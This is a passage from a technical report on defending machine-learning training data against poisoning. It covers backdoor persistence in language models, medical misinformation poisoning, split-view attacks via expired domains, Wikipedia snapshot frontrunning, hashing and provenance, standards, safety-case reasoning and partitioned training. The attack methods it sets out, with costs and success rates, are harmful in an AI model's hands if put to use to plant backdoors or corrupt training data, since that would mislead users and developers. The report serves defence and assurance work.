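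Other work suggests that post-training does not simply erase what a model learned earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied ordinary text about AI rather than poison, and found that the text's effects on a model's behaviour remained after post-training. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks did not reverse them either.

A developer could measure persistence directly by planting harmless backdoors. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest adding them to large training runs at different poison rates and testing the finished model. For example, a made-up phrase could cause the model to answer with a particular harmless word. If the developer added the poisoned documents before filtering, the test would also measure how many survived each stage. The developer would learn little about poison with a very different form, so they would need to plant several kinds.

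### Checking medical claims against a knowledge graph

Filters that check the form of text have particular difficulty catching false statements. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a large collection of training text, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%. The attack needs no trigger, so a patient could receive a harmful answer to an ordinary question.

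Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. If an answer recommends a drug for a condition and the graph contains no such relationship, the software flags the answer. In their tests, this caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

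This check examines what a model writes, so it does not remove poison from the training data. Its advantage over the pipeline filters is that it compares claims with an outside source rather than with other web text. It would treat honest mistakes and deliberate lies the same way, so it is useful even without an attacker.

Developers could in principle screen training documents with the same method, but false alarms would be a serious problem. If 0.001% of documents were poisoned and the check wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, it would delete more than 1,000 good documents for every poisoned one it caught. Many of the good documents lost could be about new treatments not yet in the graph. Screening only medical text would reduce the loss. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend similar content checks for computer code, such as confirming that a program behaves as intended.

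### Poison in captioned images

Models that connect pictures with language learn from images and captions collected from the web. CLIP, a common design, uses one network for images and another for text, and trains them to give similar features to a picture and its caption. Developers can use such a model as a filter. It computes the similarity of an image's features *u* and its caption's features *v* as

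similarity = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and discards pairs below a threshold. This removes captions such as "click to enlarge", as well as many dirty-label poisons. A picture of a stop sign with the caption "speed limit sign" should have a lower score than one with an accurate caption. But both captions mention road signs, so a lenient threshold could let the poisoned pair through. If the filter's own model learned from the same poisoned data, it may even associate the trigger with the wrong caption and give the pair a high score. An accurate caption on a subtly altered picture is likely to pass in any case.

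An attacker may need only a few poisoned images. Nightshade, a tool that artists use to protect their work, alters images to mislead models that train on them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 100 altered images corrupted the response of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, to a prompt. They also cite an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% (about 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned images, by buying expired web domains.

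Ordinary processing can weaken some of this poison. According to research that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite, protective alterations to images become less effective when a developer enlarges the images or adapts the training. Because resizing is routine, a pipeline might weaken these alterations without anyone intending it.

A detector designed for backdoors can compare an image with the rest of the dataset. Captioned images have no fixed classes, so methods that compare a sample with others of its class do not apply. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* instead trains a CLIP model on the suspect data and measures how isolated each image's features are among those of other images and captions.

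To save time, the method compares each image with a random batch instead of the whole dataset. Using batches may also make small attacks easier to find. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,000 contains 0.1 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image is rarely compared with others like it. In the full dataset, similar poisoned images could be close enough to each other that a rule based on distance to the nearest neighbours would treat them as normal.

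## Provenance, traceability and integrity checks

Filters and detectors look for poison in the content of the data. Developers can also check where each sample came from and who has changed it, which works even if the poison looks ordinary. Defenders of data-quality standards can cite such checks against the claim that the standards ignore attackers. In its final draft, Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists credibility, traceability and auditability among 23 data-quality characteristics. ISO/PAS 8800 includes integrity and traceability among its dataset properties.

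This reply is fair, because security engineers rely on the same kinds of records. But an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 5259-2 selects the characteristics that suit its task, so it could measure accuracy and balance and leave out traceability. The standard's list also omits integrity. ISO/PAS 8800 includes integrity, but the working definition by Abbaspour and colleagues covers only corruption and processing errors.

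The US National Security Agency and its partners use a broader definition in their guidance *AI Data Security* (2025). They treat integrity as depending partly on the data's provenance, meaning a record of where the data came from, who handled them and what changed. A file-format check could satisfy the narrow definition but not this one.

### How the mechanisms work

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer who has recorded the hash *h* of an image can therefore check a later copy *x′* by testing whether

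H(x′) = h

Hashes take up little space. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 52,000 traffic-sign images need about 1.7 megabytes.

The developer has to decide what to hash. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), from the European standards body ETSI, distinguishes data injection (adding malicious samples), data modification and label modification. Hashing each image alone reveals only changes to the images. Hashing each image together with its label also covers the labels, but the complete list must be hashed too to reveal added or deleted samples. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, released a version with hashes of the web addresses and captions, so someone could replace an image without affecting the hashes.

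An attacker who can change both the data and the stored hashes can make them match again. A digital signature prevents this. The person responsible for the data signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. Without the private key, the attacker cannot sign a replacement hash.

A version history records each change to the dataset. To protect the history itself, software can include the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

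Lₖ = H(Lₖ₋₁, change k)

If someone alters an old entry in a hash-chained log, its hash and every later hash change, so an auditor who has kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere will notice. The NSA recommends an append-only record of this kind, with each revision signed by the person who made it. The history also makes inspection easier, because if two versions of a dataset differ in 60 labels, a reviewer can check all 60 instead of a random sample of 52,000.

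Access control limits who can change the data. *Separation of duties* divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one person proposes a new label, another approves it, and a third holds the signing key. An attacker then needs accomplices or has to take over several accounts.

### Images that change after someone has indexed them

Maintainers of many web-scale image datasets publish only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, often years later. Internet domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what its addresses return. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call an attack that exploits this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

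They estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or of the similar collection COYO-700M, for $60 in 2023. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought.

| Dataset | Size (images) | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | 750,000 |
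| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | 610 |

The paper is not entirely consistent about these shares. Its text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for ten datasets, while the minimum values in its table run from 0.01% to 0.61% and include three datasets released later. Shares in either range are enough for some attacks. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025%) and left the captions unchanged. The trained model misclassified the chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of cases. A similar attack to make a model flag a particular image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

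Developers were still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked whether someone had already carried out the attack by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. They found one such domain, serving advertisements, in Conceptual Captions 3M and none in LAION-400M.

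### What hash checks prevent and what they cost

The maintainer can publish a hash of each image, and the developer's software can discard any image whose hash does not match. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainer computed the hashes before the attack. Maintainers added SHA-256 image hashes to six datasets after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool.

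Published hashes protect a dataset only if the people downloading it check them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could verify them.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Websites routinely resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, and any of these changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million from a dataset in which the researchers had found no sign of an attack. The third that matched may not be representative, since it leaves out websites that process their images.

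A *perceptual hash*, which COYO-700M includes, gives similar values for pictures that look alike, so it tolerates resizing. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so relying on this hash loses most of the protection. The NSA suggests that maintainers periodically download their own datasets again, then remove any changed images or mark them for review. Review would recover some harmless images, but with 1.8 million changes, a maintainer could check only a fraction by hand.

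### Edits made just before a snapshot

Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, called snapshots, instead of the live site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it. The copying follows a published schedule and a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before the software copies it. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning* and estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

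The researchers based the estimate on past edits and removal times, and did not edit Wikipedia themselves. They expect that editing limits and account blocks would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Smaller language editions are often more exposed. Estimates for the non-English editions in the study ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

Hashes would not help here, because the poison is already in the official copy. The remedies give moderators more time instead. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and moderators needed an average of 2.5 hours to find vandalism, the share of articles protected from a badly timed edit would be

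1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 90%

This assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism removed from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would be slightly older, and deciding which corrections to trust would take extra work. Neither remedy helps much with pages that few people watch or edits that a moderator would accept as correct.

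General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no original version to hash and no moderators. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. But deduplication removes repeated copies, so a developer would have to count them first. The rule would also exclude rare images that appear on only one site.

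### What a matching hash establishes

If the hashes match, the data are the same as when someone computed the original hash. The match is no evidence that the data were harmless at that time. The only other thing a valid signature shows is that someone with the private key approved the data.

The timing of hashing is therefore critical. The maintainers of COYO-700M took almost a year to collect it, and by its release an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. If an attacker had done so and the maintainers had hashed fresh downloads at release, the hashes would have matched the attacker's replacements. It is safer to hash the files that the maintainers originally collected and captioned.

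Carlini and colleagues assume that maintainers, curators and the people who write download tools are honest, but they suggest a public log of each dataset's contents to stop a dishonest maintainer from secretly giving one developer a different version. But if everyone receives the same poisoned version, the log shows no discrepancy. Hashes do not protect against the three cases below for similar reasons.

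Suppose 20 annotators label 2,600 traffic-sign images each, and one deliberately labels 52 stop signs as "speed limit". This annotator has permission to add labels, so access control does not block the wrong labels, and their signatures are valid. The signatures still show who supplied each label, which is useful. If everyone also mislabels 1% of images by accident, the malicious annotator's error rate is 3%. In a sample of 200 images from each annotator, a reviewer would find about six errors from this person and two from each of the others. That difference could be chance, but it is a reason to check the rest of that annotator's work.

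Separation of duties gives stronger protection. If a second, randomly chosen annotator labeled every image independently, nearly all 52 wrong labels would cause a disagreement. Honest mistakes would cause about 1,000 more, so a supervisor would have to review about 1,100 images and notice the pattern. With random assignment, an accomplice would be the second annotator on only about one in 19 of the malicious annotator's images. But labeling would cost about twice as much, and the second annotator would accept clean-label poison.

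If an attacker replaces images on a roadside camera before the developer receives them, the developer hashes the poisoned versions. Signing each image inside the camera would start the protection earlier. *Content credentials* similarly attach a signed record of origin and edits to a media file. NSA quotes a warning that such a record cannot by itself show whether content is true. An attacker could also put a sticker on a real stop sign and let an uncompromised camera photograph it. The image would have a perfect provenance record, although the attacker would still need a wrong label or another way to make the model learn the sticker.

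A supplier's signature shows that a dataset arrived as the supplier sent it. If the supplier or one of its subcontractors poisoned the data before signing, the signature will still be valid. The NSA advises developers to consider requiring a certificate that a dataset is free from *known* compromised data, but a supplier who has not discovered the poison can honestly sign one. Provenance records are more useful, because a developer needs them to split the data by supplier when looking for poison. If one supplier provided 5,200 of 52,000 images and the developer finds poison in them, the records also make it possible to set aside that tenth instead of the whole dataset.

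### Inputs that the BSI example does not trace

ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability between dataset requirements and safety requirements, which does not show where a particular image came from. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, the dataset checks do not trace the origins of two inputs.

The developer fills gaps in the dataset with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. Reviewers check random samples of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy, and would probably notice a distorted sign. But the five data requirements do not cover the image generator's own training data. If poison in that data caused the generator to draw a faint pattern on some signs, the pattern could enter the traffic-sign dataset even if no attacker had access to that dataset. The fog images carry less risk because an engineer can read the formula and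 recalculate the result.

The other untraced input is the set of pretrained weights, which come from an autonomous truck's perception network. Hawkins justifies reusing them because the two vehicles encounter similar driving scenes. This is a reasonable argument about performance, but it gives no information about the data used to train the weights. A hash could confirm that the developer received the file the truck project released, but it would still match if that project had trained on poisoned data and released a backdoored network.

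The table lists records that would trace each input. The example does not address every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, so a real project might already keep some of these records.

| Input | Check in the example | Record that would trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Images from German roads | Similar camera performance and identical resolution | Collector, date, place and a hash from the time of collection |
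| Labels and boxes | Training for annotators and random sampling | The annotator, the reviewer and every later change |
| AI-generated glare and rain | Random sampling | The original image, the settings, and the generator's version and training data |
| Pretrained truck weights | Similarity of the driving scenes | A signed hash, the datasets used and any earlier network |

Hawkins already asks the developer to log design decisions and the reasons for them, and the last two records would fit naturally in that log. If the truck's developer no longer knows which datasets it used, or refuses to disclose them, it can start from random parameters instead. This removes the inherited risk but makes training slower and more expensive.

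### Official guidance and its status

The NSA published its May 2025 guidance jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its ten general practices include tracking provenance, verifying hashes, signing revisions and controlling access. Its more specific advice would help with the inputs above. When a developer permanently alters an image to enlarge a dataset, the developer should save the altered copy as a new entry with a record of the change. A company that supplies a large pretrained model should give assurances about the model's training data. Before each training run, software should verify the database's certificate and stop the run if the check fails.

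All of this guidance is voluntary. It sometimes uses the word "must", for example about protecting data from insiders, but CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it. The agencies call filtering malicious data a "best-effort endeavor" because they consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. They advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

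Some of the guidance is weaker than its sections on hashes and signatures. It suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, which did not protect the language models that Souly and colleagues tested later in 2025. It also suggests that gradual changes in a system's performance point to ordinary drift and abrupt changes to an attack, but a backdoor causes neither until someone uses the trigger.

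ETSI's work has moved from description to requirements. In a 2021 document, ETSI found no legal, policy or standards framework specifically for the security of AI data supply chains. It published a technical report with the same title in January 2025 (Cadzow, 2025, *Polish presidency AI workshop*). Both review existing methods and identify gaps that a standard could fill.

In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and names data poisoning among the risks. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says the standard applies to everyone in the AI supply chain, so it should cover data suppliers as well as developers. A developer must meet the requirements to claim conformity. However, the Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no associated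 directive or regulation, so there is no sign there that EU law makes the standard compulsory. A customer could still require conformity in a contract.

In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warned that pretrained open-source models and datasets from public websites can increase supply-chain risks. The warning covers both a public traffic-sign dataset and an image generator downloaded from the web.

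| Measure | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Links between dataset requirements and safety requirements | ISO/PAS 8800 | Required for conformity |
| Baseline security of AI models and systems | ETSI EN 304 223 | Required for conformity |
| Traceability, credibility and auditability of data | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | The organisation selects what it needs |
| Hashes, signed revisions and an append-only history | Joint guidance from NSA and partners | Recommended |
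| Certificates from suppliers of data and models | Joint guidance from NSA and partners | Recommended |
| Management of AI supply-chain risks | Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate | Recommended |
| Methods for protecting data supply chains | ETSI report of 2021 | For information |

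## Data-quality evidence in a safety argument

Developers use an assurance argument, also called a safety case, to connect inspection records, detector results and signed hashes to the conclusion that a system is safe. They need the argument because this evidence does not show safety by itself. The broadest claim is at the top, narrower claims support it, and evidence supports the narrowest ones. A reviewer can challenge one step at a time, including any step that holds only if nobody has tampered with the data.

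### The data argument in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building safety arguments. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the model, each with a reusable argument pattern. Richard Hawkins, its lead author, also wrote the BSI traffic-sign example, so it shows how the pattern for data works in practice.

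| Element of the pattern | Content | In the traffic-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim (G3.1) | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | The development, internal test and verification images are sufficient |
| Strategy (S3.1) | Argue from the data requirements | Argue from DR1 to DR5 |
| Claim (G3.2) | The requirements are sufficient to make a safe model possible | Data that meet DR1 to DR5 can produce a model that scores at least 0.90 |
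| Claim (G3.3) | The data meet the requirements | Validation results for each requirement |
| Justification (J3.1) | Reasons for the types of requirement considered | Why relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness are the right types |

Claim G3.2 requires the developer to show only that the data make a safe model possible, because AMLAS acknowledges that data alone cannot guarantee one. If someone removed the attacker's 52 stickered stop signs from the traffic-sign dataset, for example, the other 51,948 images could still produce a safe model. The claim covers missing data but not harmful additions, so the full dataset supports G3.2 even though training on all of it may produce a backdoor.

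Claim G3.3 has a different weakness, which is that developers could justify a discrepancy without realizing that poisoning caused it. AMLAS requires them to justify any discrepancy between the data and the requirements. This is sensible because no real dataset is perfect. Some classes are naturally rare, for example, and some dangerous scenes are impractical to film. But poison often appears only as a small discrepancy, if at all, and a slight excess of speed-limit signs is easy to explain innocently. A reviewer could ask what rules out a deliberate cause before accepting that explanation.

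The data stage of AMLAS does not mention an attacker, but some of the evidence it suggests would make an attack harder. For label accuracy, its examples include requiring at least three people to agree on each label and using several data sources to avoid systematic errors. Labels from one dishonest annotator, or data from one compromised source, would then conflict with the rest. Under AMLAS, the verification team should also look for realistic ways the model may fail and keep the verification data hidden from the developers. A team that considers sabotage realistic could include stop signs with stickers in that data.

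Justification J3.1 is a natural place to ask why the types of requirement do not include freedom from deliberate alteration. The reason might be that security engineers deal with it, in which case the argument should refer to their work.

### The missing premise

Developers who rely on data-quality evidence often reason that the dataset meets its requirements, so the data do not make the model unsafe. Written out in full, the inference needs two more premises:

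1. The dataset meets its requirements.
2. A dataset that meets these requirements has no accidental defect serious enough to make the model unsafe.
3. Nobody has deliberately altered the data.
4. Therefore, the data do not make the model unsafe.

The justification for the data requirements supports premise 2. The conclusion does not follow without premise 3, which usually goes unstated. For example, the 52 images of stickered signs come from a suitable camera, show signs that exist on UK roads and have correctly drawn boxes, but they can still plant a backdoor.

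A developer could try to drop premise 3 by extending premise 2 to cover deliberate defects as well. The requirements would then have to exclude every harmful sample an adversary could design, which clean-label poison makes very difficult. Otherwise, the developer could support premise 3 with evidence, or replace it with a weaker premise, such as "nobody has added more than 20 samples", and train the model in a way that tolerates that many.

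Premise 3 may well be true, especially if a small trusted team took and labelled all the images. But if the safety argument doesn't state it, the developer might never collect evidence for it, or reconsider it after adding a new supplier or downloading a pretrained network.

Quantitative safety targets can hide the same omission. The traffic-sign component must detect stop signs in 95% of the relevant frames. Suppose it misses 3% of ordinary frames and 90% of frames in which the sign has the attacker's sticker, and one frame in 1,000 has such a sticker. The overall miss rate is

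0.999 × 3% + 0.001 × 90% ≈ 3.1%

This is well within the 5% allowed, but an attacker can choose the junction, and the miss rate there is 90%. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) similarly warns that an argument overestimates safety if it ignores a relevant factor. Its example is the quality of the test data, but the same applies to an attacker.

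### Assurance claim points in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on assurance arguments. According to its August 2024 draft, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk, so the document focuses on principles for building an argument for each project. Annex B (informative) gives an example argument for supervised learning.

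The annex includes three examples of *assurance claim points*. An assurance claim point marks a place where the argument could be weak and attaches a separate explanation of why people should trust the argument there. In the draft, one example supports an assumption (ACP-A2), one an inference (ACP-S1) and one an item of evidence (ACP-E5). The following table illustrates how a developer could use all three to address poisoning, and does not reproduce the annex.

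| What needs support | Example | Question about poisoning | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assumption | Nobody has deliberately altered the data | Who had the opportunity? | Access records, signed revisions and a list of suppliers |
| An inference | Data that meet the requirements do not make the model unsafe | Could a harmful sample meet every requirement? | A threat analysis of each requirement and tests with planted poison |
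| An item of evidence | Inspectors found that 99% of labels were correct | Would the inspectors recognise a poisoned sample? | The inspectors' results on samples planted as a test |

This approach gives premise 3 a place in the argument, but a developer still has to think of it, and a causal analysis can help. Burton (2022) proposes combining four categories of evidence within a causal model of safety in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. An analyst who starts from a car failing to stop at a stop sign and works back through the possible causes is more likely to reach deliberate relabelling than one who starts from a list of data-quality properties.

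### Whether to leave attacks to security standards

Many engineers would give the whole problem to security specialists, for good reasons. Safety engineers estimate how often faults occur, but an attacker's choices have no stable frequency. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 already has a suitable method, *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA). The analyst lists the assets that need protection, which can include a training set, describes how someone could attack them, and rates the possible harm and the difficulty of the attack. The standard also refers to ISO 26262 so that security and safety work fit together early in a project.

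*AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), by the industry association GlobalPlatform, supports this division of labour. It recommends adapting existing threat analysis, testing and supply-chain management to AI, and lists ISO/PAS 8800 among the relevant standards. Wooderson and colleagues also discuss poisoning under security rather than safety.

Others doubt that ordinary security work will cover poisoning. *FRAME* (2025) argues that existing cybersecurity risk frameworks are robust against conventional threats but were not designed for attacks that exploit how a model learns. The paper offers its own framework as the remedy, so it may overstate the gap. But GlobalPlatform's advice to adapt threat analysis also implies that the usual analysis is not enough.

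*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how the gap could arise in practice. This case study of a model that estimates a battery's state of charge focuses on ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, on the grounds that they are sufficient for a system without complex sensors. That is a reasonable choice among safety standards, but a developer who followed only those two might never examine data poisoning, which Wooderson and colleagues list as a threat to battery-health prediction, a closely related function.

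Some researchers argue that good data management and ordinary security reduce the risk, whichever department is responsible. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed publicly documented attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It concludes that existing techniques outside machine learning can largely prevent such attacks or make them less likely to succeed. For poisoning, it recommends cryptographically signing each sample together with its label. Signatures would not stop poison already present when the data was signed.

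The same review looked for documented poisoning by attackers who lacked full knowledge of the system and found none, so its advice on poisoning is based on less practical experience than its advice on other attacks. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) presents poisoning as a greater concern, reporting that several sources confirm it in practice, but it also recommends standard security principles. Both papers support the claim that good practice lowers the risk, but an assurance argument must specify which attacks the practice stops and how reliably.

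These positions can be partly reconciled if security engineers analyse the threats and safety engineers state the assumption of no tampering, citing the analysis that supports it. This arrangement fails if the threat analysis covers only the finished model or predates a change of supplier. Before relying on the analysis, a safety engineer should check that it covers the training data and any pretrained network.

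No known published safety case cites data-quality evidence specifically against poisoning. Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so this is only weak evidence of what they do in private. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), one of the more detailed public examples, applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. It counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the AMLAS process produces, many of which would have room for evidence about tampering. Abbaspour and colleagues complain that surveys of driving datasets often lack concrete examples that trace a safety goal to a measurement of the data.

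### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) also separates data quality from security, but within one law. Article 10 requires the datasets for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires providers to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or pretrained components.

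| Case | Article 10 | Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs labelled "speed limit" by mistake | Errors in the data | Not an attack |
| Stop signs labelled "speed limit" by an attacker | Errors in the data | Data poisoning |
| Subtly altered images with correct labels | Possibly no error | Data poisoning |
| Foggy images deleted by an attacker | Incomplete data | Manipulation of the data |
| A backdoor in a pretrained network | Not visible in the new dataset | Model poisoning |

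A provider cannot satisfy Article 15(5) with data-quality evidence alone, because Articles 10 and 15(5) impose separate duties. But the same evidence can help meet both. For example, an inspection that finds relabelled stop signs helps with Article 10 whatever caused the errors, and with Article 15(5) if someone investigates the cause.

Article 15(5) first requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and an annotator with permission to add labels may not be one. The later passage on manipulated training data has no such limit, so it is safer to read that passage as covering insiders. The words "where appropriate" also leave the provider to judge which measures a system needs.

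The two articles do not apply directly to most cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval laws, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they adopt further rules under those laws. The developer of a traffic-sign component would therefore have these duties only indirectly, if at all, while the developer of a high-risk medical system would have them directly.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026).

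In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing separate standards on dataset quality and on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Wooderson and colleagues described the cybersecurity standard as being at an early stage in August of that year. Following a standard gives providers a legal presumption of compliance only after the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. ETSI's EN 304 223 is already available, but nothing in its catalogue entry suggests that it gives this presumption.

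### Tests with planted poison

To support a claim about poisoning, a developer needs to know how often the checks would miss it. Tests with planted poison, like those for a single detector, can measure this for all the usual checks together. Suppose the checks stop every one of *n* planted attacks. The true miss rate *m* could still be above zero, because the chance of stopping *n* independent attacks in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence:

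m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Independent tests | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The tests must be independent, which makes them a lot of work. If a developer plants 300 images with the same yellow sticker and a detector flags them all, that is closer to one successful test than to 300, because the detector would probably find or miss images with the same trigger together. A fair set of 60 tests needs 60 separate attacks with different triggers, classes and numbers of images. Most detectors also require training a model for each test.

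A poisoning attack should count as missed if a model trained on the data that pass the checks still learns the backdoor, so each test needs another training run.

The upper limit applies only to attacks like the ones the developer tried. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 60 for each of five kinds of attack: stickers, flowers, faint waves, blended images and changed labels. The overall limit of 1% holds only if an attacker is equally likely to use each kind. Each kind has only 60 tests, so its own limit is 5%. The tests provide no limit for a sixth kind, or for an attack designed around the developer's checks.

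Developers can test human inspectors with less effort by mixing wrongly labelled images into the inspectors' normal work and counting how many they report. The inspectors should not know which images are planted, or they will look harder than usual. Developers should record a hash of each planted image beforehand and use the list to confirm that every one has been removed before training.

Sixty successful tests would therefore support only a narrow conclusion. For example, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the checks miss at most 5% of attacks that use visible stickers on 50 to 200 images. This claim supports one part of the argument, and a reviewer can compare it with the threats that the security engineers consider likely.

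### Guarantees from partitioned training

Another kind of evidence does not depend on finding the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a training method that guarantees a prediction against a limited number of poisoned samples:

1. A hash function assigns each training sample to one of *k* groups, called partitions. The assignment depends only on the sample itself, so adding or removing other samples does not affect it.
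2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. All the classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Each poisoned sample enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 11 classifiers look at a stop sign. Eight vote "stop" and three vote "speed limit". In the worst case, each poisoned sample moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit":

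| Poisoned samples | Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Stop |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | Stop |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Stop |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Speed limit |

The result is therefore safe from any two poisoned samples. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the guarantee covers

ρ = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

added or removed samples. Ties can reduce this by one, depending on which class the method prefers in a tie. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it is equivalent to removing the original and adding a new version. The guarantee in the example therefore covers two added images but only one altered image.

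The guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like, so it also covers clean-label poison and adaptive attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it covers backdoors too, as long as the trigger would not fool classifiers trained without poisoned data. But each guarantee applies to one input, so an 8–3 vote on a plain stop sign guarantees nothing about the same sign with a sticker. In principle, a vehicle could count the votes for every sign it sees and treat a narrow lead as a warning, but it would have to run all the classifiers each time.

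The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 training images from GTSRB. They also tested a version that protects only against changed labels, in which every classifier learns from all the images but uses only its own group's labels. The third column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct, guaranteed classification.

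| Changes covered | Groups | Changes tolerated for half of the test images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or removed samples | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Added or removed samples | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| Changed labels only | 50 | 25 | 97.1% |
| Changed labels only | 100 | 50 | 96.8% |
| Changed labels only | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

With 50 groups, each classifier learns from about 780 images, or 18 per class. Li and colleagues reached 97.87% clean accuracy on the same benchmark with ordinary training and a different network. If that is a fair baseline, the general guarantee lowers clean accuracy by almost nine percentage points and increases errors about fivefold. On a road, those additional errors could cause more harm than the attack the guarantee protects against.

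The general guarantee would also not cover an attacker who adds 52 images. The number of added images it covers can never exceed half the number of groups, so covering 52 would require at least 104 groups, even if all the classifiers agreed. Accuracy had already fallen to 56% with 100 groups.

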